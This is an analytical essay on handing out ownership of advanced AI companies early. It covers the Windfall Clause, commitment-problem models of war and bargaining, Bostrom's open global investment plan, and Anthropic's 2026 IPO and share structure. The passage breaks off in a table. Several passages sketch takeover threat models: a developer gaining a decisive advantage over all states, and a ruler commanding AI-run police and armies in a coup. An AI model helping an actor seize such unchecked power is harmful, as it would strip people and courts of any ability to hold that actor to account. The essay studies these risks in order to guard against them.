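# Distributing ownership of AI before any actor gains a decisive advantage

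## What it means to hand out ownership in advance

Distributing ownership of AI in advance means giving people, public bodies or states a share in the companies and machines behind advanced AI before it is clear who will gain most from them. The idea is a response to worries about concentrated wealth and power. If AI systems take over most of today's paid work, income will go mainly to the owners of those systems, and a developer with a large enough lead might become too strong for anyone to tax or sue. Taxes, welfare payments and charitable promises deal with the gains after they arrive, whereas an advance transfer happens while developers still have rivals and still have to obey courts.

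Two hypothetical AI developers are each worth $100 billion. One pledges 20% of its future profits to a public charity, while the other transfers 20% of its shares to the same charity today. If each company later earns $10 billion a year and pays all of it out, the charity gets the same income from each, $2 billion a year.

The shares and the pledge differ in what the charity has on the first day. If it has the shares, it can sell them, for somewhat less than $20 billion because so large a sale would push the price down. It can also borrow against them, or keep them and vote if they carry votes. If it has the pledge, it has only an expectation of being paid. The difference grows if the developer changes its mind. A developer that made the pledge can keep the money by not paying, and the charity then has to sue if the pledge was a binding contract, or complain in public if it was not. A developer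 that gave away the shares would have to get them back by persuading a court or a legislature, or by falsifying the register of the company's owners.

However, the shares do not give the charity cash on demand. A company normally owes its shareholders no dividend until its board declares one, and a fast-growing developer may reinvest all its profits for years. A profit pledge with a clear formula could well pay sooner.

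Both gifts also depend on many of the same conditions. The company has to survive and make money, somebody has to keep honest accounts, and courts have to be able to rule against the developer and enforce their rulings. Whether these conditions would survive a great upheaval in power is debatable. *on owning galaxies*, a sceptical essay about the belief that shares in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, will one day buy moons and galaxies, attributes this belief to a lack of imagination about the future.

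Real pledges vary in how tightly they bind. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a strongly binding one, in which AI companies legally commit to donate part of any enormous profits they make, and sign before any of them has a serious prospect of making such profits. The amount owed depends on a firm's profits as a share of annual world output. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the slice between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the paper's worked example, a firm earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next slice and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of about $488 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that firms might escape through contractual loopholes or creative accounting, and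 they thought careful drafting could deal with part of that. They had no remedy within the clause itself for a firm that deliberately flouts the contract, so even a pledge signed early remains a promise and does not give the recipients property.

One of the least binding arrangements is a pledge by the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to give away 80% of their personal shares. The pledged shares were worth about $112 billion at the company's IPO price in November 2026, but Anthropic's own filing describes the pledge as a voluntary and revocable expression of intent with no legal force (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

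Anthropic has also moved shares, and its case helps show when a transfer begins. It put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might give to charities or pay money directly to particular groups of people, and the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and by late November it had announced no timetable for distributing anything. No outsider yet owns anything they could sell or defend in court. For a future beneficiary, the fund is closer to a pledge with the money set aside than to the 20% transfer in the example. Anthropic puts its total commitment to public benefit at roughly 20% of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*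 (2026), a figure that includes earlier pledges as well as the fund.

### Claims, enforcement and control

An *ownership claim* is a right somebody already holds to part of an asset, its income or its control. A nurse who owns ten shares in a chipmaker has an ownership claim, but would not have one if the chipmaker's founder had only promised the nurse those shares.

Ownership combines rights that can be held separately. An *income right* entitles its holder to part of what the asset earns, and a *control right* lets its holder help decide how the company or its machines operate. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a share structure that separates these rights. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry the same economic rights as the shares on public sale but no votes except where the law requires them.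 The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no economic rights, and it belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. Another single share without economic rights lets a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. Members of the public who buy Class A shares get income rights and one vote per share, but their combined votes can never exceed 49.9%, and the filing warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

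Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, pointed out that a co-founder who parted with all but 2% of their Class A shares would keep a say over the Class F vote. So a company can spread its income across millions of people while control stays where it was. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, his plan for AI companies with shareholders all over the world, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) allows for a milder split between income and control. He sketched share classes with one, ten and a thousand votes per share, all sharing in profits, and added that ideally both profits and votes should be widely spread.

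*Enforcement* is whatever makes a claim effective against someone unwilling to honour it: courts, police, armies, or physical control of the asset. For example, if a company refuses to register a buyer's shares, a judge can order it to do so, and officers can seize its bank account if it still refuses. A government's ability to take over a data centre on its own soil is also enforcement.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to give its holder complete domination of the world. Here, *decisive advantage* means a lead in AI large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals together, including states. A company would have one if its AI could disable every army's weapons and communications before any of them could respond. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. *Decisive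 strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Domination may also require far more than the power to destroy. A weapon that could ruin every country, including its owner's, would frighten everyone but still leave its owner unable to govern them.

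An elected government could gain a decisive advantage and still lose cases before its own judges. The harder case is a *sole controller*, meaning one person or tightly knit group that commands every means of enforcement after gaining a decisive advantage. An example would be a president whose police and army consisted of AI systems loyal only to that president, with no foreign power able to resist them. Until now, rulers have needed soldiers, officials and informers, any of whom might refuse an order. Bostrom notes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would allow widespread automation of policing, propaganda, intelligence analysis and military force, and that this could lend itself to coups.

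### Schemes ordered by control over capital

Many proposals exist for sharing AI's gains, most of them developed in response to unemployment or inequality, with little thought given to control by a single actor. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals in five steps, from least to most, by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. They set aside how the state would raise the money and how much it would raise.

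The first option is philanthropy, in which the owners of the machines give to everyone else, perhaps to keep their standing with one another, and citizens control nothing. Trammell and Ho knew of nobody who proposes relying on this, since a shock or a new bargain among the rich could end it. Bostrom doubts that it would be enough, partly because nobody knows how generous people would behave after such a change, but he sets out an argument that it might be. If one mildly generous person ended up with a thousand galaxies and gave away a thousandth of them, everyone now alive could have ten solar systems.

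Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and citizens have limited control over AI firms because they elect the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state, adds slightly more control because the state can also act as a shareholder and collect dividends from a firm that has moved its business abroad. With universal basic capital, each person gets income-earning assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, and receives the dividends and casts any votes without going through the state. The last step adds an off-switch, a device that lets each owner redirect, shut down or even destroy a piece of valuable equipment. Trammell and Ho grant that this may sound cartoonish, but they include it to illustrate the extreme of tangible control.

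People who want to move along this ordering usually point to the decline of labour. Workers in industrial economies could strike, and Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy and the welfare state may have spread partly for that reason. Once robots do the work, a citizen living on basic income has nothing to withhold. Yet nearly every rich country makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour employers do not value highly, and Trammell and Ho see no fundamental reason why that could not continue. In their account of how this works today, when one rich citizen cheats on taxes, the others in effect enforce the rules, because their taxes fund the legal system that makes the cheat pay. This requires many taxpayers, none of them stronger than the rest combined.

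Trammell and Ho offer three possible reasons for a state to hand out capital rather than cash, which people could use to buy shares if they wanted. People may save too little or invest badly. A state may be able to manage investments, or install off-switches, more cheaply than millions of individuals could. And concentrated capital may harm people who own none of it, if the richest can turn machines into political power. The third reason matters most for early distribution, because it means one person's shareholding also protects others. Cash would then not be enough, since people who see only a private benefit in owning shares will buy fewer than the public interest calls for.

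The ordering ranks the schemes by control, not by safety. Even as a measure of control it is rough, as Trammell and Ho say. A democratically run wealth fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than millions of scattered small holdings would, and basic capital in the form of non-voting shares gives them no say at all. Safety also depends on other things. A wealth fund keeps everyone's stake in one place, which helps a government that wants to use it well but also helps anyone who seizes the government. Off-switches on critical infrastructure create new dangers. A pension that most voters expect to draw one day may be harder to abolish than a shareholding that few of them understand.

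The ordering also does not account for when the distribution happens. Shares that reach people's accounts this year are already claims, whatever the motive behind them, but a government that passes a law today to share out AI profits in 2035 has only made a promise, however far along the ordering its scheme sits.

### Who must act, and who can stop them

A more useful way to compare these instruments is to ask who must act at each step for the claim to pay, and who can stop them. Under the Anthropic founders' pledge, each founder must decide to give, and can stop the gift by doing nothing. An outsider who holds a share in their own name gets money if the board declares a dividend or if someone buys the share. A hostile board can block dividends but cannot forbid every sale, though a buyer who expects no dividends will not pay much.

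The same questions, put to each step of Trammell and Ho's ordering, give these answers in a country with working courts:

| Scheme | What a citizen holds | Who must act for it to pay | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing until the gift arrives | The donor | The donor |
| Universal basic income | An entitlement under current law | Legislature, tax office, payment agency | A new majority in the legislature |
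| Sovereign wealth fund | A stake through the state | Company boards or buyers of shares, fund managers, government | Boards that withhold dividends; a government that keeps the money |
| Universal basic capital | Assets in the citizen's own name | Company boards, or a buyer | Boards, controlling shareholders, a state that takes the assets |
| Capital with an off-switch | The same, plus a device | As above for income; the owner alone for the switch | As above for income; anyone able to disable the device |

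Moving down the table removes some of the people an owner depends on, but not all of them. Basic capital no longer needs a yearly vote of the legislature, but it still needs a board or a buyer, backed by a register and a court. An off-switch doesn't pay anyone by itself. It lets its owner threaten to shut the machines down, which works only if the people running them would rather pay than lose them.

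A sole controller would be added to the last column of every row, because that person could stop the donor, the legislature, the fund manager and the board, and no court could overrule the decision. The controller might still have reasons to let some payments continue.

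## Why a share is easier to agree on before anyone has won

An early transfer can happen only if developers consent or a government compels them, and both are easier at some times than at others. The argument for acting early rests on five premises.

1. Nobody yet knows which developer will win.
2. Developers who might lose value insurance against losing.
3. The eventual winner will have no use for that insurance.
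4. Nobody will be able to make the winner keep a promise.
5. A transfer made now changes what other people already hold, so it doesn't need the winner's later consent.

Developers might accept a deal today that the eventual winner would refuse later, because none of them knows who will win and a share would insure each of them against losing. They should exchange shares rather than pledges because the winner could break a pledge.

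### Ten developers and one prize

Suppose ten equally strong developers compete for a prize of 100, and each has a one-in-ten chance of winning all of it. Each developer's utility, meaning how much it values an outcome, is the square root of its wealth. The first 25 adds as much utility as the next 75, so each developer dislikes risk.

A developer that keeps all its own shares has a one-in-ten chance of winning 100, which gives it a utility of 10 (the square root of 100), and otherwise gets nothing, so its expected utility is 1. If the ten developers swap shares until each owns a tenth of every company, each gets 10 for certain, with a utility of about 3.16. Each would value the gamble the same as a certain payment of 1, so all ten should be glad to swap.

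If the ten companies have only talked about pooling ownership when one of them wins the race, the winner would refuse to go ahead, because it could keep 100% of its shares instead of 10%. But if they have already swapped shares, the other nine own 90% of the winning company. To get those shares back, the winner would need the owners' consent or somebody's help in taking them.

Real developers are not equally strong, and a favourite will want more than a tenth. In the example, a developer whose chance of winning is *p* expects a utility of 10*p* from refusing a deal, so it accepts an equal tenth only if *p* is below about 32%. Above that, it needs at least *p*² of the pool. A favourite with a 50% chance would want a quarter, and nine rivals who split the remaining chance equally would each settle for about 0.3%, which leaves most of the pool to bargain over. A favourite with a 90% chance would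 want 81%, and one certain to win would want everything. A deal therefore remains possible long after one developer becomes the favourite, but the terms get steadily worse for the others.

The argument for agreeing early assumes that everyone agrees on each developer's odds of winning. A developer that has secretly made a breakthrough knows its odds are better than its rivals think, so it will turn down terms that look fair to them. Its refusal might reveal the breakthrough, so it may give a false reason for hesitating.

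The value of the insurance depends on how badly off a developer would be if it lost. Suppose each of the ten developers already has 100 from other businesses. Keeping its own shares is then worth about 108.5 to each developer and pooling is worth 110, so the gain from pooling falls from 9 to about 1.5. A rich parent company may not care much about insurance, and an investor who owns part of all ten already has it. A founder who wants power more than money might even prefer a one-in-ten chance of everything to a guaranteed tenth. The premise holds best for a company or country with little to fall back on.

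Pooling also has drawbacks. If ten developers each own a tenth of every company, each keeps only a tenth of what its own extra effort earns, and competition authorities would probably object to rivals owning one another.

### Why the winner's promise counts for little

A *commitment problem* arises when one side will later have both the power and a reason to break a deal, and both sides know it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Similarly, a developer with a decisive advantage could break a deal without fearing retaliation later, unlike a supplier who cheats a customer and may lose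 next year's orders.

Fearon wanted to explain why rational states fight when war is costly and some peaceful settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that power shifts. A rising state might sincerely offer to be moderate later, but its rival knows that it can demand more once it is stronger. The rival may then attack early to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. This can happen even when both sides understand each other's motives.

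*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. That surplus is the total to be divided minus the sum of what each side could secure by fighting.

For example, two patient states share land that yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently reduce the yield to 80. The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 60% chance next year. If its rival fights now, the rival has a 70% chance of winning the land, so it can expect 56 a year on average. If the rival waits, the rising state can demand 48 a year, the amount it would expect from fighting next year, which leaves the rival 52. The rival therefore fights, even though both states would have been better off with a binding agreement that gave the rival 60 a year and the rising state 40. If the rising state's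 chance of winning were going to grow only to 50%, the rival could expect 60 a year by waiting, and there would be no war.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any one state develops it. Under Powell's condition, the speed of a shift in power matters as much as its eventual size. If AI shifted power gradually, the two sides could keep adjusting their bargain.

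A political version of the Coase theorem, an idea from economics about bargaining over harms, holds that rulers and citizens should agree on whatever policy creates the most wealth and then split the gains. Daron Acemoglu's 2003 article *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* explains why they often fail to. Such a bargain needs an outside enforcer. Police and courts normally enforce agreements within a country, but they can't enforce one against the people who command them. Citizens who pay a ruler to behave can't stop the ruler from taking the money and misbehaving anyway. If a ruler gives up power in return for a pension, the new government can stop paying it.

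People sometimes keep promises that they could break. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) reports a laboratory test in which participants cooperated more than the paper's model predicted when they had little ability to commit themselves, and less than it predicted when they had a lot. Only large improvements in the ability to commit significantly raised their joint gains. The winner's promise may therefore be worth something, although a laboratory cannot offer anyone a prize the size of the world economy.

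Weak regulation can even do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models companies that develop a technology and share its profits. Under some weak safety rules, one company invests less in safety than it would have with no rule. Other rules leave both companies better off, because each can rely on the other's investment, and the companies would be willing to pay for such rules. Developers may therefore want a regulator, provided that it is in place while they all still need one.

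### Changing what others hold

Fearon also argues that if a rising state can hand over some of the sources of its new strength, its rival has less to fear and less reason to attack. He interprets the old European diplomatic practice of compensation this way. When one power gained territory, the others expected gains of their own, and sometimes got them.

This only partly supports the premise about transfers. Fearon's rising state gives up strength, and the nearest equivalents in AI are chips, data centres, copies of the models and perhaps votes over their use. A share that gives only a right to income makes its holder richer but doesn't change who would win a confrontation, so it still relies on an outside enforcer.

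Giving up strength can also make a side fear further demands. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. According to Powell, such a concession leads to war only if it raises the recipient's chance of winning a war by a large enough amount. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the increase has to be about 25 percentage points. Developers or states that exchange control over AI might therefore do better to transfer it in small steps.

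In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) studied a transfer of control inside a country, the spread of voting rights in the nineteenth century. In their model, a rich elite holds power over a poor majority that is organised enough to try to overthrow it only in some years. In those years, the elite can tax itself and pay the poor, or it can give them the vote.

The poor can see that the elite will stop paying as soon as the danger passes. If dangerous years are rare, one year of payments isn't enough to make the poor give up a revolution, so the elite extends the vote instead, even though it will pay more in tax under democracy than it would have paid in occasional transfers. If dangerous years are common, the elite has to keep paying, so the poor can believe its promise and it can keep the vote to itself. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why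 Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state.

Britain widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. But historians and economists can interpret this record differently. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the first reform answered a threat of rebellion, and they cite statements by Earl Grey, the prime minister in 1832, as support. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpreted those statements.

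In *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) also corrected the mathematics. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on it, the correction concerns the proposition that sets out when the elite pays and when it shares power. The exact threshold therefore deserves less trust than the general mechanism, in which people who expect to lose their leverage ask for power rather than payments.

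### The public is not in the pool

The ten developers insure one another because each might win. A schoolteacher has no chance of winning the race, and neither does a country without a leading developer. If the ten admitted an eleventh member with no chance of winning, each developer's guaranteed payment would fall from 10 to about 9.1. They might accept that out of kindness, but they would get no additional insurance in return.

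So the public needs leverage of its own, and even a little can win it a large share. Suppose the ten developers have pooled their shares, and a government has an even chance of being able to stop the whole project. Each developer now has an even chance of getting 10 or nothing, which is worth the same to it as a certain 2.5. The ten would therefore hand over up to three-quarters of the pool to remove the threat.

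Governments can refuse AI developers licences, electricity connections and public contracts. Workers can strike, and voters can replace a government that won't use its powers. Some of this leverage may not last. Strikes lose their force if machines do the work, and a developer with a decisive advantage could ignore the refusal of a licence. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor majority can credibly threaten revolt only in rare years, so it has reason to demand something lasting while it can. The public has the same reason now. People in countries with no AI industry to license or tax have far less to bargain with.

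### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause falls between a pledge and a transfer, because firms agree to it well before they pay. O'Keefe and colleagues use annual profits of at least 1% of world output as a rough trigger, because the marginal rate in their schedule rises from 1% to 20% at that level. A firm with profits equal to 2% of world output would owe about a tenth of them. O'Keefe and colleagues put Apple's 2018 profits at about 0.06% of world output and found no firm in history that would have reached the 20% bracket.

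Committing early to share the gains from AI is cheap for a firm because it is unlikely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year, forever, from 2060. Discounted at roughly 10% a year, that commitment would have cost about $650 million in 2019. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year. The cost rises in proportion to the firm's chance of having to pay, so a firm with a 10% chance would be giving up about $6.5 billion.

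Timing also matters legally, because American courts judge directors on what was reasonable when they made a decision. Facebook granted its chief executive stock options in 2005, when a valuation put the company at only $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the grant was proper because nobody could have counted on such a rise, and that the same reasoning protects a board that signs the clause while a windfall is improbable. If the company had already won, its board would find it much harder to use this argument to defend giving away $488 billion a year.

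The clause is a contract between each signatory and "distributors", the bodies that would receive and spend the money. A distributor could sue for payment. Small payments would be due even before a real windfall, and a firm that had already paid 1% for some years would struggle to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. The early payments would also force the distributors to set up their procedures while little money is at stake.

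O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm might volunteer a share to gain goodwill, recruit more easily and reduce its risk of heavy taxes or expropriation. These incentives are mild forms of public leverage, and they work only on a firm that still needs customers, staff and governments.

### Would firms sign?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an earlier mathematical model of an AI race. Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

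Unlike the firms in the ten-developer example, these firms don't mind risk as such. Their choices depend on "enmity", which runs from 0, if a firm likes a rival's victory as much as its own, to 1, if it considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster. When all the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

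Under the clause, the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize. Firms may dislike the causes that receive it, and donation enmity *d* measures this dislike on the same scale from 0 to 1. The clause makes losing less different from winning, so enmity *e* shrinks to *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). Suppose the firms in the example pledge half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2. Enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader gives away half the prize, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.40 to about 0.65 of a full prize because it is much more likely to have a prize. So even firms that place no value on insurance may have a reason to share.

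The paper's standard case has two firms, with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If they choose before learning their capabilities, both gain from pledging the entire prize as long as donation enmity is at most about 0.4. Firms are more willing to join when they have more rivals, closer rivals or more hostile ones. In some dangerous races, they would fund causes they like less than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues found that firms that know their positions are often even more willing to sign, and concluded that firms would rarely want to leave a clause they had joined early.

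In the paper's formulas, however, a leader whose lead is at least as large as its enmity would choose full safety without any clause, so it gets nothing in return for its donation. This happens in about 56% of races in the standard case, where two capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2 and a lead of 0.5 is enough. Those leaders would rather have no clause, as expected from the premise about the eventual winner.

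The results also depend on the model's assumptions that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs and that the winner then pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They also left out the case in which each firm knows only its own capability when it signs, because a pledge would then give some indication of that capability.

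*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of when firms release artificial general intelligence. In the model, fear of coming second pushes firms to release early if the loser gets nothing, but not if the two rivals split the gains equally. The paper suggests a windfall clause to arrange this split, but O'Keefe and colleagues' clause gives money to good causes, not to the runner-up. A swap of shares between rivals, as in the ten-developer example, comes closer to the equal split in the model.

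### A share is also a promise

The main objection to the whole argument is that a share is also a promise. A share is an entry in a register, and it has value because a state has undertaken to make the company respect it. An early transfer therefore replaces the winner's promise with the state's, and Acemoglu's difficulty returns because no higher authority can make the state keep its promise. Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote has the same gap. They assume that an elite cannot take the vote back once it has granted it, because excluding people becomes harder after political parties have formed, but they accept that coups happen.

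The exchange is still worth making as long as different people, with different interests, control the developer and the state, because judges and officials may then have their own reasons to refuse a developer that wants its shares back. If the winner of the race also controlled the state, the same person would be making both promises.

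## Wide private shareholding in AI developers

A schoolteacher can buy a stake in any AI developer that sells shares to the public, but cannot join a pool of developers who insure one another. Bostrom's 2025 plan, which he calls open global investment, builds on this kind of shareholding. One or more companies would develop AGI, investors from all over the world would own them, and a host government would regulate them and promise not to seize them. He thinks the AI industry already roughly resembles the plan, and he uses the plan partly to argue against nationalisation.

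### Open global investment

In the paper's fullest version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", sells shares on a stock exchange to private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Ideally, charities with a duty to benefit all of humanity acquire a significant portion. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival powers, can also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

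People everywhere might be able to buy shares that carry one vote each. Bostrom suggests that only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI should be able to buy shares that carry ten or a thousand votes, and that founders and other key parties could receive some of the thousand-vote shares. The United States might also offer countries the right to buy these shares if they restrict exports of AI chips.

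He gives the vote numbers only as an illustration, but they show how much a shareholder's share of the votes could differ from their share of the profits. Suppose AGI Corp has a million shares, of which 900,000 carry one vote, 99,000 carry ten and 1,000 carry a thousand. Holders of the thousand-vote shares would get 0.1% of the profits and about 35% of the votes. A country that reached its 20% limit by buying only one-vote shares would get a fifth of the profits and about 7% of the votes.

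The host government would keep its power to regulate. It could block a dangerous product, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. But it would give up the options of nationalising the company, taxing it punitively and forcing foreign shareholders to sell their shares.

In this version, governments would also help AGI Corp gain a big lead. They might subsidise it, limit its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors without antitrust objections. This conflicts with the case for distributing ownership early, which relies on nobody knowing who will win and on rivals still being able to resist the leader. A summary of the plan on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI risk, nevertheless rates the one-company version as "low" for concentration of power and a national project as "high". The "low" rating is hard to accept unless the shareholders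 and the host government can restrain the company after helping it win.

Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better. If there are several, an investor can buy a few shares in each plausible winner. This gives the investor much the same insurance as the ten developers got by swapping shares, without requiring any agreement among the developers.

He intends the plan mainly for an intermediate period that ends when full superintelligence arrives, after which he thinks governance may need fundamental changes. He hopes the plan will get the world to that point with less conflict and with influence more widely spread. He does not argue that a share bought in 2026 will entitle its owner to a fixed part of whatever comes afterwards.

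### Legal barriers to expropriation

Foreigners will not buy many shares in an American AI company if they expect the American government to take it once it succeeds. Bostrom therefore wants to make expropriation as difficult and expensive as possible, partly by copying the methods of oil and mining companies that operate in unstable countries. AGI Corp could hold some of its intellectual property through overseas companies and put data centres in several countries, so that a seizure at home would capture only part of the business. Political leaders could repeatedly pledge to respect its property, preferably in laws and treaties. Several foreign governments might even hold keys without which its American data centres could not run.

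For protection, his proposal relies mainly on ordinary property law, which he considers more dependable than an international agreement. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. Even if the Senate has ratified a treaty, American courts will follow a later act of Congress that conflicts with it. By contrast, both American and foreign shareholders can sue under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires due process and just compensation when the government takes private property.

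The protection is incomplete. Bostrom notes that the United States has frozen or seized foreigners' assets during national security crises, and that a large enough majority could amend the Constitution.

Compensation may also fall far short of what an AI investor has lost. American courts normally set compensation at market value at the time of the taking. If a government took a developer just before a breakthrough the market had not foreseen, the owners would get the old price and lose the gains they had bought the shares for. Payment can also come very late. The US military seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, and the Supreme Court awarded the tribe compensation in 1980, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

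### The inequality comparison

By Bostrom's estimates, open investment would spread ownership more equally than a national project belonging to the American people, who are only 4.2% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. He puts it at about 0.96 for an American national project and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership around the world.

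If some fraction of people own equal parts of an asset and everyone else owns none, the Gini coefficient is 1 minus that fraction. With 4.2% of people as equal owners, it is 0.958, which reproduces the first figure.

The second figure is a guess, because standard databases do not measure world stock ownership precisely. Bostrom started with an estimate of 0.889 for all wealth in 2022 and raised it slightly, since shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but about 35% of total wealth.

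By the same formula, a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 corresponds to 8–10% of the world's people owning all the shares equally. So even if the guess is right, open investment would be equivalent to roughly doubling the number of owners in the national project, and 90% or more of humanity would still own no shares.

However, world stock ownership is not split between people with equal holdings and people with none, and the Gini coefficient cannot show how many people own no shares. It would be 0.91 if 9% of people owned all the shares equally, or if the richest 1% owned 92% of the shares and everyone else split the remaining 8% equally. In an AI boom, about 7.5 billion people would have no shares to gain from in the first case, while everyone would have some in the second.

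The ranking could reverse if enough people own no shares. If a fraction *f* of the world's people own shares, and the Gini coefficient among owners is *g*, the coefficient for everyone is 1 − *f*(1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.8 and 45% of people own shares, the result is 0.91, which is within Bostrom's range. If only 20% own shares, it is 0.96, the same as for the national project, and if fewer do, the national project is more equal. Bostrom's estimate doesn't settle this because it is based on wealth of all kinds, not on the number of shareholders. A family that owns a house and no shares makes the distribution of wealth more equal without having a stake in an AI company.

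The two arrangements also favour different people. A poor American would have an equal stake in the idealised national project and perhaps none under open investment. A rich German would have no stake in the national project but could buy one under open investment. A subsistence farmer in Malawi would probably have no stake in either.

Bostrom replies to this kind of objection by arguing that governments in many countries would tax their residents' dividends and capital gains and could spend the money on people who own no shares. He acknowledges that taxes on the company itself would go mainly to the country where it is incorporated. He also doubts that a national project would stay under democratic control. For example, Harry Truman, as vice-president, did not know about the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died.

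The comparison does support the modest conclusion that open investment includes many well-off foreigners whom a national project would exclude. It helps people with no savings only indirectly. Bostrom suggests that governments, religious organisations and charities could buy shares for them.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 was the first by a major AI lab, and it resembles the open part of the plan. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. The company sold roughly 956 million of them, and existing shareholders sold the rest. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so the offering was about 5.4% of it. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at $97.17,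 which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven large technology firms, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the IPO. Afterwards Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, each a much larger stake than all the shares sold in the public offering.

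Individuals could apply for shares through banks and brokers in quite a few rich countries. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic公布向全球散户配售的网络*, listed ones in Germany, France, Spain and six other European Economic Area countries, as well as in Switzerland, Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada. About 15% of the offering went to individual investors, according to Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). That is about 0.8% of the company, worth $12 billion at the offer price. Anyone else with a suitable broker could buy once trading began, but the first trades were at $111.50.

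The public also missed the growth that went to Anthropic's founders and earlier investors. The company was worth $1 billion when Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on Bostrom's paper, turned down an invitation to invest, and about 1,500 times as much by the time the public could buy shares. Dai objects that the plan legitimises huge rewards for people who, in Dai's view, made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating wealth from people who invested under the existing rules. He would accept somewhat higher taxes on the largest fortunes, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion, but says taxes close to 100% would be incompatible with the plan.

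### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out how the company separates income from control through five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Income right | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public buyers and the founders, among others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |
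| F (one share) | The founders' company | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
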